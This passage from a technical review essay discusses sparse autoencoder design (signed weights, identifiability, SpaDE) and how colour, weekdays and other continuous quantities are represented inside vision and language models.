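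The standards of agreement also differ. Belsten and colleagues compared the broad arrangement of the vectors, not their exact angles. The SAE threshold of 0.7 would be far too lenient for colour, because it lets vectors match when they are up to about 45° apart. If six vectors are spread evenly in three dimensions, about 90% of all directions are within 45° of at least one of them, so two unrelated colour dictionaries would appear to share most of their vectors.

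A fairer comparison would fit the colour dictionary from many random starts and measure how far each vector moves compared with chance. The SAE equivalent of using five image collections would be to train on activations from different bodies of text, such as news, fiction and computer code, and check which features recur.

### Allowing negative weights

Non-negative weights suit colour because the tails in opposite directions differ and because red and green aren't exactly opposite. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that requiring non-negative weights is a mistake for language models. It shows that an SAE's encoder resembles the first step of an iterative sparse coding algorithm. This algorithm starts with every weight at zero, changes the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, and then applies a rule that makes them sparse. An SAE takes this step once, using a separately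 learned matrix in place of the dictionary.

The sparsity rule depends on the penalty. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each correspond to a different penalty, but all three also forbid negative weights. An SAE of any of these types therefore needs two vectors for an axis such as male and female, or positive and negative sentiment. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size, along with their signs:

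$$a_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $u_i$ is the encoder's value for feature $i$ before the rule applies. In one example, a single feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

They trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and report lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most levels of sparsity. They also steered models towards safer responses to harmful requests. On one layer of Qwen3 4B, the safety score rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with their method and to 78.2 with TopK. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with their method and to 75.2 with TopK.

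These gains are modest, and they don't show that language models represent concepts on signed axes. Each vector in a signed dictionary can be used in two directions, so the dictionary has twice as many directions as a non-negative one with the same number of vectors. It could therefore reconstruct activations better even if the two directions of each vector represented unrelated concepts.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tests this possibility. Its SAE gives each feature one threshold above zero and one below, so the feature is off between them and can be positive or negative beyond them. The researchers motivate the design with pairs such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". If a share $p$ of all features came in exactly opposite pairs, a signed SAE would need $1 - p/2$ times as many vectors as an unsigned one. It needs three extra numbers per vector, but each vector has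 2,048, so by their calculation it saves parameters if more than about 0.3% of features are paired.

They trained SAEs at three locations in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 features active at a time, a signed SAE with 16,384 vectors reconstructed activations about as well as a non-negative one with 32,768. The signed SAE's explained variance ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.2 points higher. But much of the larger dictionary was never active, including 74% of it at one location, which makes this result less impressive. Compared with a non-negative SAE of the same size, the signed one was better at two locations, slightly worse at three, and about equal at the sixth.

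The researchers then asked whether the two ends of a signed feature have opposite meanings. They took 150 features that were active in both directions and gave two language models unlabelled examples from each end. The models agreed on 135 features and found a clear opposition in only two. They judged the two ends unrelated in 64% of cases, almost the same as the 65% for ends paired at random. AbsTopK features showed no more opposition, and neither did pairs of nearly opposite vectors from a non-negative SAE.

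The judges agreed only moderately with each other, and for 64% of the features at least one judge couldn't even partly interpret both ends. They may therefore have missed some oppositions. But they recognised the clear opposites that the researchers included as a check, so nameable axes are probably rare among these features. One of the few exceptions separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones.

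Nearly opposite vectors in an SAE usually don't represent opposite concepts, so they are more like the antipodal pairs in toy networks than like red and green.

The signed features did behave as axes when the researchers intervened on them. They pushed each feature strongly in both directions and compared the effects on the model's next-word predictions, using a score that is 1 when the effects are exactly opposite. The average score was 0.83 for signed features. For random directions it was between −0.35 and −0.49, because both pushes disrupted the predictions in similar ways. It was also negative for pairs of nearly opposite non-negative features. A signed feature can therefore be a good two-way control even though its two ends have no common theme.

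### Making two runs agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted SAEs to be nearly identifiable, meaning that two runs produce almost the same dictionary and almost the same weights for each activation, apart from the order and sign of the vectors.

Two SAEs with the same dictionary could still represent the same activation with different features, even if they were equally accurate and used the same number of active features. Suppose that four dictionary vectors lie in one plane. Two of them can be combined to reach any point in the plane, and so can the other two. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this problem exist, but not that SAEs usually learn them.

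The colour dictionary avoids the problem because it penalises the sum of the weights. In the worked example, red with yellow and red with green could both reproduce the colour. Both use two vectors, so a limit on the number of vectors wouldn't separate them. A penalty on the sum clearly favours red with yellow. This may be one reason ReLU SAEs are more repeatable than TopK SAEs.

Nelson and colleagues modified a TopK SAE by allowing negative weights with the AbsTopK rule, penalising overlap between vectors that are likely to be active together, and replacing the one-pass encoder with one that corrects the weights at each of five steps. They proved that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the data accurately, the vectors active together overlap little, and the data contain enough different combinations of features. When they later checked the proof by computer, they found that one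 assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it.

They tested the changes on artificial data with 4,096 known features in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. In the table, dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between matched vectors from two runs, ignoring sign. Feature agreement is the number of features active in both runs for an input, divided by the number active in at least one run.

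| Version | Artificial data: error | Artificial data: dictionary agreement | Pythia: error | Pythia: dictionary agreement | Pythia: feature agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed weights | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed weights, overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Signed weights, overlap penalty, five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

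On the artificial data, the full set of changes solved the problem almost completely. But these data favoured signed weights, because about half of the true weights were negative. A non-negative SAE would have needed two vectors for every true feature, and it had only enough for one each.

On Pythia, signed weights made the two runs agree more but slightly worsened the reconstruction. The five-step encoder gave the lowest error and the least agreement. The same happened on DINOv2, where signed weights raised the error from 0.217 to 0.235, and the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.191 but reduced feature agreement to 0.356. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, since the more flexible encoder can reconstruct the activations.

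The overlap penalty helped more narrowly. It raised feature agreement on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472 when a form of matching pursuit replaced the encoder in finding the weights. With the SAE's own encoder, the penalty improved agreement on DINOv2 but not on Pythia. Even the most stable version still activated different features for many inputs. The more stable features were also no better at detecting concepts, as all four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing.

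The higher error with signed weights conflicts with the results of Zhu and colleagues, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may be responsible. Results from the sign-aware study also suggest that other details of the design can matter as much as the sign. At one location in Pythia-1B, the signed AbsTopK explained 67% of the variance, a non-negative gated SAE 71% and the signed gated SAE 74%.

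### One signed axis or two directions

A single signed vector describes two concepts well if they lie on one line, on opposite sides of a neutral point, and never occur together. Red and green never occur together, but they don't lie on one line. In the worked example they are 140° apart, so a signed vector that fits red exactly would leave 41% of green's squared length unexplained. A signed vector halfway between red and the opposite of green would leave about 12% of each unexplained. Two non-negative vectors fit both colours exactly, and each can follow its own tail of the distribution.

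Positive and negative sentiment may fail for a different reason. A film review can praise the acting and criticise the plot. On a single signed axis the two would cancel, and the review would look neutral. Two non-negative features could record both, but only if the model stores them in directions that aren't exactly opposite. If the directions are exactly opposite, no dictionary can distinguish a mixed review from a neutral one along that line.

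To settle the question for a given pair, researchers could collect activations for positive, negative, neutral and mixed texts. They would subtract the neutral average from the positive and negative averages, then measure the angle between the two results. An angle close to 180° would favour one signed axis. They would also check whether mixed texts differ from neutral ones along either direction, and compare how well one signed vector and two non-negative vectors reconstruct the activations for new texts with the same number of active features.

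The neutral texts are essential because the positive and negative concepts are exactly opposite by construction when measured from the midpoint between their average activations, whatever the model does with them. Steering methods often take the difference between these two averages as the direction for a concept.

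## Colour and other continuous quantities inside models

If the colour explanation also applies to neural networks, colour itself should be the clearest case. A vision model learns from millions of photographs of skies, leaves and flowers, so its activations might favour the same four hues that sparse coding finds in pixels.

### A warped ring of hues

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They made pictures, each showing a single square in one of 100 hues evenly spaced around the HSV colour wheel. For each hue, they averaged the activations that the image part of the model passes to the language part, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1.

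The 100 vectors form a closed ring, with neighbouring hues side by side. The ring is warped, and the hues that people call green bunch tightly together. The similarity between two vectors falls as their hues move apart on the colour wheel, reaches a minimum somewhere beyond 90°, and then rises again, so the vectors for opposite hues don't simply point in opposite directions. The arrangement is nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their tables of similarities.

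Savietto and colleagues think the ring is warped to fit the categories of language, though they leave open whether the language part of the model causes this. The colour wheel may also contribute, because HSV doesn't space hues evenly for human eyes and a wide range of its greens look much alike. Spacing the 100 hues by perceived difference would show how much of the bunching remains.

The models do use these directions. The researchers extracted vectors for six colours in the same way and swapped one colour's vector for another's while a model processed photographs. The model then reported the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases. Linear classifiers detected the colours in test images almost perfectly, but swapping the classifiers' directions worked only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma. A direction can therefore detect a colour very accurately without being the one the model uses, and the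 same risk applies to SAE features.

### Human categories and colour names

In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven image encoders with a model of human colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. They gave the encoders images of 330 standard colour chips, as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and tested whether colours with similar memberships also had similar activations. They then removed the part of this agreement that perceived colour distance could explain.

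On the spheres, the two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images without labels or text, had correlations of about 0.67 before this correction and 0.46 after it. No other encoder exceeded 0.58 before the correction or 0.28 after it. The encoders trained on images with captions had correlations between −0.03 and 0.28 after the correction.

This suggests that a model can organise colours in a fairly human way without learning colour words, as the colour explanation predicts. But the encoders also differed in their training data and size. The human model computes its categories from red, green and blue pixel values, and a masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct pixels. Correcting for perceived distance doesn't remove similarity in pixel values, so that similarity may account for some of the masked autoencoders' lead.

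Captions can also make a model's use of colour less human. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 440,000 pictures of a shape against a plain background. When the shape and background were both coloured, CLIP chose the right colour for the shape 83% of the time. When the shape was black, white or grey on a coloured background, it was right less than 0.2% of the time and nearly always gave the background colour. When the picture showed a colour's name printed in a different colour on a white background, CLIP chose the named colour 81% of the time and the colour of the letters 17% of the time.

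They also found that the hues preferred by CLIP's colour-selective neurons closely follow the distribution of hues in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs (a correlation of 0.965). This is weaker evidence that image statistics shape the neurons than it looks, because the researchers identified each neuron's preferences from the ImageNet patches that activated it most, so common hues had more chances to appear.

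### Has anyone found the four hues?

These three studies do not find four privileged hues in opposed pairs, but they were not designed to test for them. Igali and Shamoi's human model, for example, has nine hue categories and treats them all alike.

Other work on opposed colours has found different pairs. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) measured which hues most excite and most inhibit each unit in trained image networks. The main axis ran from green to magenta. Training increased the share of units tuned to those two hues and reduced the share tuned to red, yellow, cyan and blue.

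Image generators give a similar result. Many of them work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate autoencoder produces. Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, passed 300 plain coloured images through one of these autoencoders. Three principal components accounted for over 99% of the variance, and they ran roughly from dark to light, from green to magenta and from blue to orange. They suggest that the two colour axes follow peaks in the hues of the training images.

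Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, did the same with 400 plain images and the generator FLUX.1. Three components accounted for essentially all the variance. One was lightness, and the other two formed a circle of hues, with stronger colours further from the centre. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, used natural images and found one brightness direction and two opponent-colour directions in each of five autoencoders.

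Opponent axes are common in image models, but they are weak evidence for the colour explanation, because principal components of colour are opponent for geometric reasons, almost regardless of the images. An evenly sampled set of plain colours also can't show heavy tails, which depend on how often each colour occurs in nature.

None of these studies fitted a non-negative sparse dictionary to a model's colour activations. A researcher could do so by showing a model natural colours in their natural proportions, whitening the activations within the colour subspace and learning six vectors. If the subspace at the chosen layer is just a linear copy of the pixel colours, whitening removes every difference between the two except a rotation, so the result would match the one for pixels whatever the model had learned. A deeper layer with a warped ring would be a better test.

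### Covering a ring with arcs

A circular feature doesn't fit the idea that each concept has its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, and breeds of dog exclude each other, so both are reducible. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and are both nonzero at nearly every point.

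Two vectors could span the plane of the circle, but both would have to be active almost all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected an SAE to learn many vectors in the plane and use only a few for each point. To find such sets, they grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found rings for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century, and in Mistral 7B for days and months. Changing activations along these rings showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to do arithmetic with days and months. The ring shape may come from the text, since a similar ring of months appears in simple word counts.

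A small calculation shows why extra vectors help. Suppose that $n$ vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The cheapest exact code with non-negative weights uses the two vectors nearest to each point, and its average total weight is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

When evenly spaced unit vectors encode points on a unit circle using non-negative coefficients, the smallest possible sum of the coefficients averages 1.27 for four vectors, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Each extra vector lowers this average a little, just as new vectors shortened the codes in the colour study.

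Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from such a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature covered an arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. The researchers worry that an SAE could use its features on common continuous shapes instead of learning rarer concepts. In one simulation, they assumed that the most common feature was a shape whose loss kept falling slowly however many vectors were added. A dictionary of 100 million vectors then represented only 3 million of the features in the data. The plain circle wouldn't take up that many vectors, because its loss levels off after dozens. The researchers don't know whether real SAEs have this problem.

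### Readable pieces of a larger whole

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such pieces in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five SAE designs on layer 19, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many vectors as the layer has dimensions, with 64 to 256 active features. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The activations for colours lay on a curved surface, with hues arranged in a circle and lightness as another dimension. The activations for temperatures, ages, days and years also formed smooth shapes.

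Under one definition, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures the shape that a continuous quantity forms inside a model if it represents every point on the shape with the same small group of features, and the group has no more features than the shape has dimensions. None of the SAE designs tested did this. Reconstruction kept improving as more features were included, well beyond that number, because many partly redundant features each covered a region of the shape. When the quantity was the calendar year, most SAEs had some features for the final digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

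Such features would probably score well on an auto-interpretability test. If an SAE divides the hue ring into 24 arcs, the description "turquoise" could accurately predict one feature's activity without revealing that turquoise lies between green and blue, or that all 24 features represent positions on the same ring.

SAEs trained from different random starts learn different but readable features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this instability may arise partly because the same shape can be divided in several equally good ways. On an even circle, for example, 24 arcs that start at red are no better than 24 arcs that start slightly to one side of it. The colour data don't have this ambiguity because their heavy tails favour particular hues.

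Mutual exclusion is also weaker evidence that two features are opposites when the ring is finely divided. In an exact sparse code, only neighbouring arcs can be active together, so with 24 features, 252 of the 276 pairs exclude each other, and most of these pairs aren't opposites. Bhalla and colleagues use exclusion to find features that belong together. They fit a statistical model of which features are active at the same time, separating direct links between features from how often each is active. Without any labels, this recovered groups for colour, temperature and political bias, and one for uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, didn't separate the known groups clearly.

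*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds the groups into the SAE instead, so one unit can represent a subspace. As a test, it compares how these units and ordinary SAE features divide the ring of months.

### When the pieces are the right description

Dividing a ring loses little if the model uses only a few points on it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that this is true of weekdays. They moved the activation for a weekday around the ring at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's later activations and predictions barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

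Engels and colleagues suggested that the space between days might represent the time of day, since "early" shifts an activation towards the previous day and "late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues also found these shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by only about a minute, whereas moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring changed the time by one to two hours.

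Seven features, one for each day, may therefore describe this ring better than a continuous angle does. Weekdays are an easy case for this argument because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work. The 100 hues that Savietto and colleagues tested fill the spaces around their ring, but that doesn't show whether the model's later layers treat hue as continuous. Researchers could test this by moving an activation around the hue ring and looking for sudden changes in the model's answer.

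### What each design assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design can find only concepts arranged the way its encoder assumes. A single feature can detect a concept only if the region where the feature is active matches the region the concept occupies, and the encoder limits the shapes the feature's region can take.

| Design | Region where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
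|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | A set of wedges | Those that differ in direction and need equal numbers of features |
| SpaDE | A region around a chosen point | Those that lie far enough apart |

Grey shows the problem with a flat boundary, because it lies in the middle of the colour space with other colours all around it. No flat boundary can separate grey from the rest. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE for such cases. Each feature $i$ has a point $w_i$, and the encoder computes

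$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, d(x)\big), \qquad d_i(x) = \|x - w_i\|^2.$$

Sparsemax turns the distances into non-negative weights that add up to 1, most of them zero. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much of the weight goes to the nearest points.

The researchers tested the argument on four kinds of data:

- In two dimensions, they made clusters at different distances from the centre. ReLU and JumpReLU features detected an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 scores for an inner one never exceeded about 0.5. SpaDE reached 1.0 on both.
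- In 128 dimensions, they made five clusters that spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when its fixed number of active features exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more features for the larger clusters.
- In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best features identified the parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower.
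- In the image model DINOv2, with ten classes of photograph and 200 features, SpaDE had the best single-class detectors and reached a perfect score for a few classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

These tests suit SpaDE because they treat concepts as mutually exclusive clusters. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on such concepts and don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. Natural colours, however, don't form separate clusters. The matching-pursuit SAE similarly suits concepts arranged in a tree.

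The argument is stronger for single features than for whole dictionaries. The encoder's assumptions limit what one feature can mean, so a single ReLU feature can't represent a ring. But a group can preserve that shape, as Engels and colleagues showed by recovering rings from groups of ordinary SAE features.

### A few vectors can cover a continuum

Colour is an example of a continuous quantity that can have a useful sparse description. Belsten and colleagues' six vectors form a basis rather than a set of categories, so they preserve small differences between hues. This dictionary wouldn't count as capturing colour under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, because it has more vectors than dimensions and uses different ones for different colours. Dividing a continuous quantity among several features is therefore not a fault in itself. But six vectors are easy to understand together, whereas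 an SAE may divide a quantity among dozens of scattered features with no sign that they are related.

An SAE may also represent a ring with only a few vectors. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs no longer divided the ring into ever finer arcs, and extra features soon stopped helping. The flat boundary of a ReLU feature probably explains this, because narrow arcs work only if all the points are about equally far from the centre. For example, a feature that is active over a 30° arc at a distance of 1 is active over about 122° at a distance of 2, and never at 0.5.

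Natural colours range from nearly grey to strongly saturated, so an SAE trained on them might also learn a few broad features. It isn't clear whether points on the hue ring in vision-language models vary similarly in their distance from the centre, because Savietto and colleagues used squares that differed only in hue and scaled every vector to length 1. Repeating their measurements with pale and strong versions of each hue, without the scaling, would show how much this distance varies.
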